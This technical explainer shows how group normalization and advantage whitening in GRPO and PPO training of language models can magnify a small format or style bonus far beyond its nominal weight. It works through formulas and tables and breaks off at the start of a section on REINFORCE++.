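# How reward normalization and advantage whitening magnify small style bonuses in language-model training

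## What reinforcement learning does with a reward before it updates the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models usually apply it after a long phase in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model, the reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between answers. In training for mathematics or code, the score often comes from a short program that checks the final answer.

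Training code usually transforms the scorer's reward before using it to update the model. It subtracts averages, divides by measures of spread and averages over pieces of text, mostly to keep training steady. These steps also change how much each part of the reward counts, so a part meant as a tie-breaker can count as much as the main goal.

### One round of training

In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt in a set. The G responses to the same prompt form a group, and all the responses used in one update form a batch. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, used 64 responses per question, while Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists a default of 8 for that trainer in the open-source library TRL.

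Next, the scorer gives each response a reward, which is a single number. The training code subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model typically gets on the same prompt, and may then rescale the result. This result is called the advantage. A correct answer has an advantage near zero if the model always gets the question right, and a large positive advantage if it usually gets the question wrong.

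Last comes the update. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and assigns each a probability. When only the finished response receives a score, every token in it gets the same advantage. For one token the push on the model's parameters θ is

$$\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where π is the model's probability for that token and Â is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. An advantage of 2 pushes twice as hard as an advantage of 1, so the size matters as well as the ranking.

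Two common algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its descendant GRPO, restrain how far the model can move on one batch of samples. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion (20 percent by default in TRL) in the direction set by its advantage, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This limit does not remove differences between advantages, and it has no effect when the model is updated only once per batch, which is also TRL's default.

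### A reward with a small bonus in it

Suppose a designer wants correct answers to mathematics questions and would also like the model to put its reasoning and its final answer inside the right tags. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.05 for the right tags:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = 0.05,$$

where s is 1 if the tags are right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the task reward, the score for doing the job. The second is the style bonus, a small extra for a surface feature such as format, length or tone, and λ is the bonus weight. A response can earn 1.05, 1, 0.05 or 0.

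Rewards of this shape are ordinary. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) used almost the same one, with 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, describes an accuracy reward and a format reward that the developers added together at equal weight. In *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), on a small model that reasons about video, the format reward gave 0.5 for the tags and up to another 0.5 as the reasoning grew longer, so that format could match the 1 point for accuracy. (Its authors departed from a plain sum of the two rewards, because they wanted longer reasoning only alongside correct answers.)

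Such terms have practical purposes. A program has to find an answer before it can check it, so *DeepSeek-R1* required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box. Longer responses take more computation, and a response that hits the length limit may stop before it reaches an answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists three projects with format rewards (Open-Reasoner-Zero, Logic-RL and DeepScaleR) and a fourth, DAPO, that penalized truncated responses.

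How much the format bonus helps is less clear. The survey found no rigorous ablations, which would compare otherwise equal runs with and without the bonus. It also notes that in Open-Reasoner-Zero the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. After that, nearly every response earned the bonus, and subtracting the baseline cancels a bonus that every response earns. A length bonus may continue to have an effect because responses can keep differing in length. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left out format rewards, on the grounds that they can hinder exploration, and scored only correctness.

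### The GRPO advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its baseline from the group. For response i with reward rᵢ,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}.$$

The standard deviation, std, measures spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The stabilizer ε is a very small constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. The original formula omits it, but practical versions often include one, and *AgentMath* (2025) writes it as δ. Papers on GRPO also use ε for the limit on how far a probability may move, but here it always means the stabilizer. Group normalization means subtracting the group's mean from each reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

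Take eight responses to one question, two of each possible kind. The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.501.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right tags | 1.05 | +0.525 | +1.05 |
| Correct, wrong tags | 1.00 | +0.475 | +0.95 |
| Wrong, right tags | 0.05 | −0.475 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, wrong tags | 0.00 | −0.525 | −1.05 |

After normalization, having the right tags raises a response's advantage by 0.10, which is the effective weight of the bonus. This is twice the nominal 0.05, but the weight of correctness has also doubled, from 1 to 2.00. In this group, correctness therefore still counts twenty times as much as tags, as it does in the original reward.

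The standard deviation has two versions. The population version divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of responses, and the sample version divides by one less. All worked numbers here use the population version, as does the early RLHF code described below. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), like some other papers, uses the sample version for its batch statistics. In a group of eight, the sample version makes every advantage about 6 percent smaller, so the 1.05 in the table becomes 0.98. In a group of 64, the difference is under 1 percent. The ratios between advantages within a group are the same with both versions.

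### Why developers normalize, and where the habit came from

One reason to divide by the standard deviation is to control the size of the updates. Without the division, scoring correct answers at 100 instead of 1 multiplies every advantage by 100, and a learning rate that suited the old reward no longer suits the new one. Hugging Face warns that switching the division off makes update sizes depend on the raw scale of the rewards and on the make-up of the batch. Dividing removes the effect of the choice of units, but it rescales a small reward in the same way whether the reward is small because of its units or because somebody wanted it to count for little.

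A second reason to normalize rewards is that the scales of learned reward models are arbitrary. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarizing Reddit posts and trained reward models of three sizes on the same human comparisons. The average score was about 2.1 for the smallest model, 0.9 for the middle one and 4.8 for the largest. The averages also varied between random seeds, and nothing about the summaries explains these differences.

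*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs* notes that a baseline changes the variance of the gradient but not the order of good and bad responses, and that high variance can make training unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) says that earlier work centred rewards on zero for every prompt to reduce variance.

The practice goes back to the first RLHF experiments on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs of the starting model, to keep its scale consistent across training. They also penalized the model for drifting away from the starting model, with a coefficient β. The strength of that penalty relative to the reward depends on the reward's scale, so normalization helped keep the effect of a given β consistent.

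Their code also contained a function called "whiten", which Huang and colleagues reproduce. It subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides the result by the square root of the sum of the variance and 0.00000001, so the divisor is never less than 0.0001. The PPO code could apply this function to rewards and then to advantages. Whitening the rewards was optional, and the code added their mean back afterwards so that only the spread changed. It left the advantages centred on zero, which is also common practice in reinforcement learning outside language modelling.

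Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening. The whitened runs produced shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred less often. At matched lengths, the two sets of runs performed about the same. Neither set used a style bonus, so the change in scaling alone altered a surface feature of the output, its length.

PPO takes its baseline from a value model, another network trained to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a correspondingly large amount of memory and computation. It may also be hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs several responses per prompt.

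GRPO calculates both the mean and the standard deviation of rewards within each group of responses to the same question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch instead. One prompt's responses barely change the standard deviation of a large batch, but in a group of eight, they determine it completely.

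The rewards also changed. *DeepSeekMath* scored each response with a single number from a learned reward model. Later projects kept the formula but applied it to sums of rewards, such as correctness plus format. Normalization was already standard by then, and it had not been introduced to keep small terms in a sum small.

### Where rescaling can happen

At five points between the scorer and the update, the training code can change how much the 0.05 counts. A single run may use several of them.

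1. The raw reward. The code can standardize the score before doing anything else with it, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their reward model.
2. Each component. The code can normalize correctness and tags separately and add the results, which is per-component normalization. TRL offers this as "normalize_then_sum"; its default adds the weighted rewards first.
3. The group. This is the division in the GRPO formula, and TRL's default. Leaving it out gives a mean-only advantage, reward minus group mean.
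4. The batch. Batch whitening rescales by statistics over all responses in the batch, as in PPO. TRL also has a hybrid that subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation.
5. The token average in the loss, the quantity that the update minimizes. The original GRPO divides each response's token terms by that response's own length, a length-averaged loss, so the same advantage presses harder on each token of a short response than of a long one.

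TRL's defaults leave a designer little of this to choose. The library's sample format function returns 1 for the right tags and 0 otherwise, and every reward counts equally unless the user sets weights. To reproduce the running example, a designer has to set the weights to 1 and 0.05. By default, the trainer then adds the two weighted rewards, divides by the group's standard deviation and averages over all tokens in the loss.

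That designer presumably reads λ as the weight of the right tags relative to a correct answer. At 0.05, the tags count for a twentieth as much as a correct answer, so good tagging should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This weighting held for the eight responses in the table, but they included both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two set the standard deviation. Many groups are tied, with all eight answers correct or all eight wrong. The task reward is then the same for every response, only the tags differ, and group normalization cancels λ almost entirely. The designer therefore needs to know in which groups, and under which of these rescalings, the tags still have a twentieth of the weight of a correct answer when the reward reaches the model.

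## Calculating how much a small bonus counts inside one group

In the table of eight responses above, the right tags counted for a twentieth as much as a correct answer. A designer can calculate by hand how much they count in another group, which depends on how much the rewards in that group vary.

### The effective-weight formula

Write t for the task reward and s for the style score, so that response i earns rᵢ = tᵢ + λsᵢ. Take two responses from the same group that did equally well on the task, one with the right tags and one without. Their rewards differ by λ. Group normalization subtracts the same mean from both, which leaves the difference alone, and then divides both by the same standard deviation. Leaving out the stabilizer for now, their advantages differ by

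$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(t) + \lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(s) + 2\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(t,s)}}.$$

This is the effective weight of the bonus. The expression under the root is the variance of a sum, computed over the G responses in the group. Var(t) measures how much the task rewards differ, and Var(s) measures how much the style scores differ. The covariance is positive if tagged responses are correct more often than untagged ones, and negative if less often. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) contains the same expansion for a reward that mixes accuracy with diversity.

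The same steps give a correct answer an effective weight of 1 divided by that root, so tags still count λ times as much as correctness within any one group. The division changes the scale of the whole group, and that scale varies a great deal from one group to the next.

Without a bonus, the standard deviation of a group's rewards varies little. In a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, it is 0.50 when four answers are right and 0.33 when only one is right or only one is wrong. When all eight rewards are equal, the standard deviation and every advantage are zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns language models that recommend products, states that with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. Adding a tag bonus of 0.05 lowers the smallest non-zero standard deviation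 to 0.0165 and raises the largest to 0.525, so the factor becomes about 32.

### Groups of eight, worked through

Each group below has eight responses. The last two columns show the effective weight of the tags when λ is 0.05, as in the running example, and when it is 0.005.

| Group | Standard deviation (λ = 0.05) | Effective weight (λ = 0.05) | Effective weight (λ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, four with tags | 0.025 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
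| All correct, one with tags | 0.0165 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| All correct, seven with tags | 0.0165 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Four correct, tags on two of those and on two of the wrong ones | 0.501 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One correct with tags, three of the seven wrong ones with tags | 0.341 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| All correct, all with tags | 0 | no difference to reward | no difference to reward |

In the first group, four responses earn 1.05 and four earn 1.00. The mean is 1.025 and every reward is 0.025 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.025. The tagged responses get an advantage of +1 and the untagged ones get −1. Four right and four wrong answers would get the same advantages with no bonus. In the second group, the only tagged response gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each.

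In the half-correct group from the earlier table, the task variance is 0.25, the tags add 0.0006, and the covariance is zero. The effective weight is therefore 0.10, one-twentieth of the weight in the first group. Covariance changes this figure only slightly. The weight falls to 0.095 if the four correct responses are exactly the four tagged ones, and rises to 0.105 if the four wrong responses have the tags.

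If the answer in the group with one correct answer had been wrong too, the standard deviation would have been 0.025 instead of 0.341, because that answer's reward accounted for most of the spread. The tags would still be on the same four responses and λ would still be 0.05, but the effective weight would rise from 0.15 to 2.

All-wrong groups give the same numbers as all-correct ones, because the mean removes whatever task reward the responses share.

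This is consistent with the constant ratio between tags and correctness. In the first group, a correct answer would count for 40 if any two responses differed in correctness, and the tags count for a twentieth of that. No two responses differ, so correctness has no effect on their advantages.

Groups like these are common. If each response is independently right with probability p, the chance that all G are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1 percent on a question the model gets right half the time and 43 percent on one it gets right nine times in ten. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) report an average of 44 percent over a large collection of mathematics problems.

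### Why a smaller λ does not help

In a tied group Var(t) and Cov(t, s) are both zero, and the formula collapses to

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{1}{\sigma_s},$$

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the style scores. The bonus weight has cancelled. Reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the tags ten times weaker in the groups where they were already weak and has no visible effect in the tied groups. The imbalance between the two kinds of group goes from twentyfold to two-hundredfold.

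Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the version that keeps the stabilizer. With b for the extra score, the advantage in a unanimous group is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{s_b + \varepsilon/\lambda},$$

where s_b is the standard deviation of the extra scores. So λ survives only inside ε/λ, and it starts to matter when λ is so small that this term is comparable with s_b. Their ε is 0.000001. With tags on half the responses, s_b is 0.5, and λ would have to fall to 0.000002 before the effective weight dropped from 2 to 1. A stabilizer of 0.0001 moves that point to λ = 0.0002. At λ = 0.005 this larger stabilizer still leaves an effective weight of 1.92. Nobody picks a bonus weight with these thresholds in mind, and a designer who did would be using a guard against division by zero as a tuning knob.

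They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without an answer key. A response earned +1 if it agreed with the most common answer among the eight samples and −1 if it did not. Agreeing responses also received an adjustment based on the model's own token probabilities, multiplied by 0.1 and capped at 0.05 in either direction. Every agreeing response therefore scored at least 0.95 and every disagreeing one −1, so the adjustment could never reverse their order. As they point out, this guarantees the order of the rewards but does not directly limit the advantages. When all eight responses agreed, the majority reward was constant, and an adjustment of a few hundredths could produce advantages of ordinary size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), on language-model agents, proves the same cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails, and describes how a shaping term (an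 extra reward meant to guide learning) can be bounded in the return and still dominate the advantage.

Normalization cancels the units of the style score along with λ. Suppose the bonus is a tone score between 0 and 1 from another model, and four of eight correct answers score 0.81 while the other four score 0.80. The advantages are again +1 and −1, as they would be for scores of 1 and 0. If the 0.01 gap is noise in the judge's scores, the update trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a real gap of 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* uses a real reward of this kind, which averages the choices of up to 40 people. If a single recommended item in a group matches one person's choice, the group's standard deviation is tiny, and that one match can produce the same advantage as an item all 40 people named. The paper describes this as a worst case, and a model trained acceptably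 on the averaged reward after the researchers also controlled the length of its lists.

With two bonuses in play, a tied group keeps the ratio between them and loses only their common scale. Say the tags are worth 0.05 and brevity 0.01, and half the responses earn each, independently of one another. The tags then have an effective weight of 1.96 and brevity 0.39. Once all eight responses have the tags, brevity is the only thing left that varies, and its effective weight rises to 2 although its λ has not changed. (A length penalty obeys the same algebra, with some complications that depend on how the loss averages over tokens.)

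### Correct answers with negative advantages

In the all-correct group with four tagged responses, the four untagged responses get an advantage of −1, so the update makes them less likely even though they are correct. A wrong answer gets the same advantage in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

This can also happen when one or two answers are wrong. A correct response without tags earns 1, which is below the group's mean if the share of wrong answers is smaller than λ times the share of tagged responses. With eight responses and λ = 0.05, this is impossible because one wrong answer is 12.5 percent of the group. With 64 responses, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, one wrong answer is 1.6 percent, and 40 tagged responses are enough to push every untagged correct answer below the mean. *GDEPO* (2026) proves in general that a correct response can get a negative advantage when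 the reward includes other terms. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same effect for length penalties, for example when 15 of 16 responses are correct.

Any method that subtracts the group's mean gives the worse half of a group of good answers a negative number, so the negative sign is not a fault by itself. Here that number would be −0.025 without the division, and the division makes it −1.

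### How large an advantage can get

When rewards take only two values, the advantages have a closed form. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives it for right and wrong answers. If k of G responses have the higher reward, those k get an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and the rest get −√(k/(G − k)). The formula doesn't depend on the two reward values, so it also applies to a tied group, with k as the number of tagged responses. If two of eight responses have tags, the tagged ones get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If three have tags, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77.

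In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, whatever the rewards. The advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most G. If one response has advantage a, the other advantages must sum to −a, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. So a² + a²/(G − 1) is at most G, which means a² is at most G − 1. The limit is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.94 for groups of 64. When all eight responses in a group are correct and only one is tagged, the tagged response's advantage equals this limit, so a bonus of 0.05 can produce the largest advantage the method allows.

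Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. They describe how, as one reward in a group grows, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and the differences among the other responses' advantages shrink toward zero. They treat this as damage, since a single corrupted reward can erase useful contrasts. When those differences come from a style bonus, the same shrinkage limits the bonus's influence, as happens with the one correct answer among eight in the table above.

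G in the bound is the number of values the code normalizes together. Some code for training agents pools the rewards from every step of every attempt, so G is much larger than the number of attempts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a limit of about 14 for its set-up.

A large advantage on one response does not mean a large push from the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on one prompt is exactly

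$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{u}_{+} - \bar{u}_{-}\right),$$

where ū₊ is the average, over the correct responses, of the gradient that makes a response more likely, and ū₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. (They set aside the limit on probability changes and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.) Since the proof needs only two distinct reward values, it carries over to a tied group, with tagged and untagged in place of correct and wrong. Four tagged responses out of eight give a coefficient of 0.5, the same as four correct out of eight when there is no bonus. One tagged response out of eight gives 0.33, which is less, even though that response has the largest possible advantage. In the half-correct group from the table, correctness has a coefficient of 0.5 and the tags 0.025.

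Equal coefficients may not move the parameters equally far, because the distance also depends on how much the gradients of the two sets of responses differ. Gwak and Ritter add that the clipping of probability changes and the drift penalty also affect it. We can't tell from the formula whether altering a model's tags takes a smaller or larger change to the model than improving its algebra.

### Groups of two

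*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) observes that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of r₁ − r₂. The response with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1, or +0.71 and −0.71 with the sample standard deviation.

For a task reward plus a tag bonus, this makes the size of λ irrelevant throughout its sensible range, between 0 and 1. If one response is correct and the other wrong, the correct one gets the higher advantage, and the tags make no difference. If both are correct or both are wrong, and only one has the tags, the tagged one gets the higher advantage, by the same margin as a correct answer over a wrong one. Training runs with λ set to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 would therefore differ only through the stabilizer and the randomness of training.

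Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same loss of information in another training method. Evolution strategies score randomly altered copies of a model and move the model toward the alterations that did better. Common implementations normalize the score differences. When there are only two differences, the normalized values are the same whether the gap between them is tiny or large. Cho and Han call the unnormalized version self-annealing because its updates shrink as the differences in reward shrink. Normalization removes this property, and it does the same to a tag bonus in tied groups, where the updates don't shrink in proportion as the responses' rewards get closer together.

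### How this can change what the model learns

For a single prompt, normalization changes only the speed of learning. The tags get a stronger push than λ suggests, so the model learns them sooner, but correctness does not suffer, because dividing a group's signal by a positive number cannot reverse its direction. Right-or-wrong rewards give an example. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with large groups and a small stabilizer maximizes (2/π) arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, and this quantity rises whenever p does.

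A model trains on many prompts with one set of parameters, though, so the updates from different prompts add up. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, gives each prompt a weight of 1/σ in that sum. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle paths, makes this weight explicit and warns that it can distort training when the designer has used the scale of the rewards to express priorities. A designer who keeps a bonus small to give it low priority is using scale in this way.

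The distortion can reverse the outcome. Suppose a model uses some style in half its responses to every prompt, and the style earns a bonus of 0.02. 80 percent of the prompts are easy, and the model always gets them right. The other 20 percent are hard, and on these the style lowers accuracy from 0.5 to 0.3. Assume the groups are large enough that their means and standard deviations match the true values. The "gap" is the average reward of responses with the style minus the average reward of those without it.

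| Prompts | Share | Raw gap | Share × raw gap | Standard deviation | Normalized gap | Share × normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | +0.02 | +0.016 | 0.010 | +2.00 | +1.60 |
| Hard | 0.2 | −0.18 | −0.036 | 0.488 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| All | 1.0 | | −0.020 | | | +1.53 |

On hard prompts, the style lowers the raw reward by 0.18, because it loses 0.2 in accuracy and gains 0.02 in bonus. It also lowers the average reward over all prompts, so training on the unnormalized reward would remove it. After normalization, the easy prompts' total push toward the style is more than twenty times the hard prompts' push against it, so the model learns the style, even though the easy prompts carry no information about correctness. If the model ends up always using the style, its accuracy over all prompts is 86 percent, compared with 90 percent if it had dropped the style.

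Retuning λ does not fix this. Under the raw reward, the style is favoured only if the bonus exceeds 0.04, so a designer can work out the threshold and stay below it. Under group normalization there is no such threshold, ignoring the stabilizer, because the easy prompts contribute +1.60 for any positive bonus. With these accuracies, the normalized total favours the style even if only 16 percent of the prompts are easy. The imbalance also grows as the model uses the style more often. When it does so 90 percent of the time, the easy prompts outweigh the hard ones by about 34 to one.

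Groups of eight behave much like the large ones here. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives 93 percent of the signal a large group gives when two outcomes are equally likely, and on the easy prompts a response is as likely to have the style as to lack it.

This result depends on the assumption that the model has a single tendency to use the style, shared by easy and hard prompts. If the model can tell the two apart, the updates need not compete. It can learn to use the style where it doesn't reduce accuracy and drop it where it does, which is better than always or never using it. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and finding out where requires training runs.

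Gao and colleagues showed that the division can change where training settles, not only how fast it gets there. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for choosing differently from the rest of the group. With four samples per prompt, the model ended up choosing the best option 88 percent of the time without the division and 70 percent with it. With eight samples, the figures were 80 and 72 percent. The effect varied with group size, and their exact calculation for groups of six shows almost none. Their bonus also depends on the other responses in the group, unlike a tag bonus, so these runs don't show how far the division would move the end point for tags.

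### When the pressure stops

Subtracting the mean removes a bonus that every response earns, and dividing by the standard deviation can remove a bonus that only correct responses earn. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an extra reward multiplies the score of every correct response in a group by the same factor, the division removes that factor. A 0.05 bonus for tags cancels in this way if all the correct responses in the group have tags and none of the wrong ones do, because rewards of 1.05 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves a similar cancellation for a bonus proportional to correctness when the format reward is constant within the group. It notes that the proof can fail when the format reward differs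 from response to response, and the problem in this report comes from format rewards of that kind.

The pressure to add tags therefore ends when all responses have them, but it does not taper off before then. When seven of eight responses are tagged, the untagged one gets an advantage of −2.65, the most negative possible. If a bonus has a natural ceiling, as one for correct tags does, the ceiling limits how long the damage lasts. Bonuses for length or tone may have no ceiling, and then tied groups keep pushing the model toward the bonus at full strength.

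When answers are equally good, such as eight correct and equally sound solutions, the bonus is meant to make the tagged ones more likely, so only the size of this push can be a problem. Some researchers use the effect deliberately. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* presents its diversity reward partly as a way to keep the model learning from groups where accuracy has no variance and the model would learn nothing under plain GRPO.

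Responses with tied scores may still differ in quality. Eight correct final answers may rest on sound reasoning in some responses and lucky guesses in others, and the tag bonus ranks them without regard to that difference. Gwak and Ritter similarly note that in their set-up a unanimous group may have agreed on a wrong answer. When the model cannot yet solve a question, one of eight wrong answers can be a single slip away from being right. If that response happens to lack the tags, the update makes it less likely and makes wrong answers with the tags more likely, as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer.

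## Normalizing over the whole batch

Group normalization divides each prompt's rewards by a separate number, which is tiny for tied groups. Batch whitening divides every reward in the update by the same number, so the gaps between rewards keep their relative sizes. If tags separate the rewards of two responses in a tied group by 0.05, that gap stays twenty times smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers elsewhere in the batch.

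*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves that rescaling a whole batch by shared constants does not change which policy is optimal. Group normalization does not have this guarantee because its scaling factor varies from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example, a style that lowers accuracy on hard prompts had a raw total of −0.020, which group normalization turned into +1.53. Dividing the whole batch by one shared value, about 0.22 here, gives −0.09, so training removes the style, as it would with the unnormalized reward.

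*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* makes the comparison by summing the squared advantages in each group. Under group normalization, the total is the same for every group whose rewards differ at all. With a batch divisor, the total is proportional to the group's reward variance. An all-correct group with four tagged responses out of eight has a variance of 0.0006, compared with 0.25 for a half-correct group, so its total is about 400 times smaller.

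### Two baselines, one divisor

A pure batch baseline ignores which prompt a response belongs to. The code subtracts the mean of all rewards in the batch from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. This works even with one response per prompt, while group normalization requires at least two.

The hybrid keeps the group for the baseline only. The code first subtracts each group's mean from its rewards, then divides all the centred rewards by their standard deviation over the batch. (A batch step can also come last in a longer chain, as in GDPO, a method that first normalizes each reward separately.)

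The table shows a group in which every response is correct and half have tags. The group is part of a large batch, and in each of the other groups half the responses are correct.

| Method | Correct, right tags | Correct, wrong tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Pure batch baseline | +1.05 | +0.95 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Both batch methods give the tags an effective weight of 0.10, but the pure baseline also pushes all eight responses up by about 1 because they scored above the batch average. Over many samples, this shared push averages out to zero, since the model can't raise the probability of every possible response at once. In a sample of eight it doesn't average out, so it adds noise. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shared push.

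*When2Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how long to reason, uses an unusual pure baseline. It samples K responses for each of M prompts, then compares the first responses across prompts, the second responses across prompts, and so on. Each mean and standard deviation is therefore computed from M rewards instead of M × K.

### How λ holds up as accuracy rises

The effective-weight formula still applies, but it now uses the variances and covariance over the whole batch. Suppose half the responses have the right tags, regardless of whether their answers are correct. With a pure batch baseline, the weights are as follows.

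| Accuracy over the batch | Weight of a correct answer (λ = 0.05) | Weight of the tags (λ = 0.05) | Weight of the tags (λ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 0.49 | 0.050 |
| 99.9% | 24.8 | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| 100% | no difference to compare | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Up to 90 percent accuracy, cutting λ tenfold cuts the weight of the tags roughly tenfold, as the designer would expect. This stops working as the batch saturates, when nearly all its answers are right or nearly all are wrong (both cases give the same numbers). With no errors left, the whole batch behaves like one large tied group and λ cancels out.

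Before that point, correctness still counts twenty times as much as tags, and the division never changes which counts more. A rare wrong answer gets an advantage near −10. But without normalization the updates would shrink as errors became rare, and whitening keeps them at full size. At 99 percent accuracy, the push toward tags is about five times as strong as at 50 percent, and it comes mostly from prompts with no wrong answers.

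In the hybrid, the divisor depends only on variation inside groups, because subtracting the group means removes all differences between easy and hard prompts. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the tags' weight, and two batches with 90 percent accuracy can give very different results. If the model gets each prompt right nine times in ten, the tags have a weight of about 0.18 with groups of eight. If it always gets 90 percent of the prompts right and always gets the rest wrong, every group is tied on correctness, the divisor is 0.025 and the tags have a weight of 2, compared with 0.17 under a pure batch baseline.

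Fully tied batches should be rare. Bay and Yearick report that 44 percent of groups were tied on average. If the other groups are evenly split, the hybrid gives the tags a weight of 0.13 at that rate, and the weight would rise to 0.89 if 99 percent of groups were tied.

Dividing by the batch standard deviation also reduces the influence of noise in a scorer. In the earlier example, a judge rated the tone of equally good answers 0.80 or 0.81, and group normalization turned this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. With batch normalization, λ = 0.05 and a batch standard deviation of 0.5, the advantages differ by 0.001.

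### Whitening rewards before advantages

Early PPO code could whiten twice, first the rewards and then the advantages calculated from them. The second whitening largely cancels any change in overall scale made by the first, so whitening twice does not magnify a bonus twice. How the code handles the mean can matter more.

If each response has a single reward, subtracting the batch mean only shifts the baseline. PPO for summarization, however, gives a reward to every token. In the system that Huang and colleagues rebuilt, each token gets a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. Subtracting the mean from these per-token rewards changes the reward for writing one more token.

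For example, suppose every summary has 30 tokens, with a reward of 3 on the last token and 0 on the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. After whitening with the mean removed, each ordinary token gets a reward of −0.19. The original code adds the mean back, which raises this to −0.09. A longer summary therefore loses reward for each extra token, although nobody added a length penalty. If the scores were negative, extra tokens would add reward instead.

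This could explain why reward whitening shortened the summaries in the test described earlier, though Huang and colleagues did not test the mechanism. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with batches of 512, and had GPT-3.5 compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. GPT-3.5 generally chose the model's summaries more often when they were longer, either because it is biased toward length or because longer summaries are better. The whitened runs' lower preference rate is therefore weak evidence that whitening damaged quality, and better evidence that a change made for numerical reasons can act like a length penalty.

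### The case against group statistics

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for batch statistics. It proposes a pure batch version and a hybrid, and raises three objections to dividing by a group's standard deviation.

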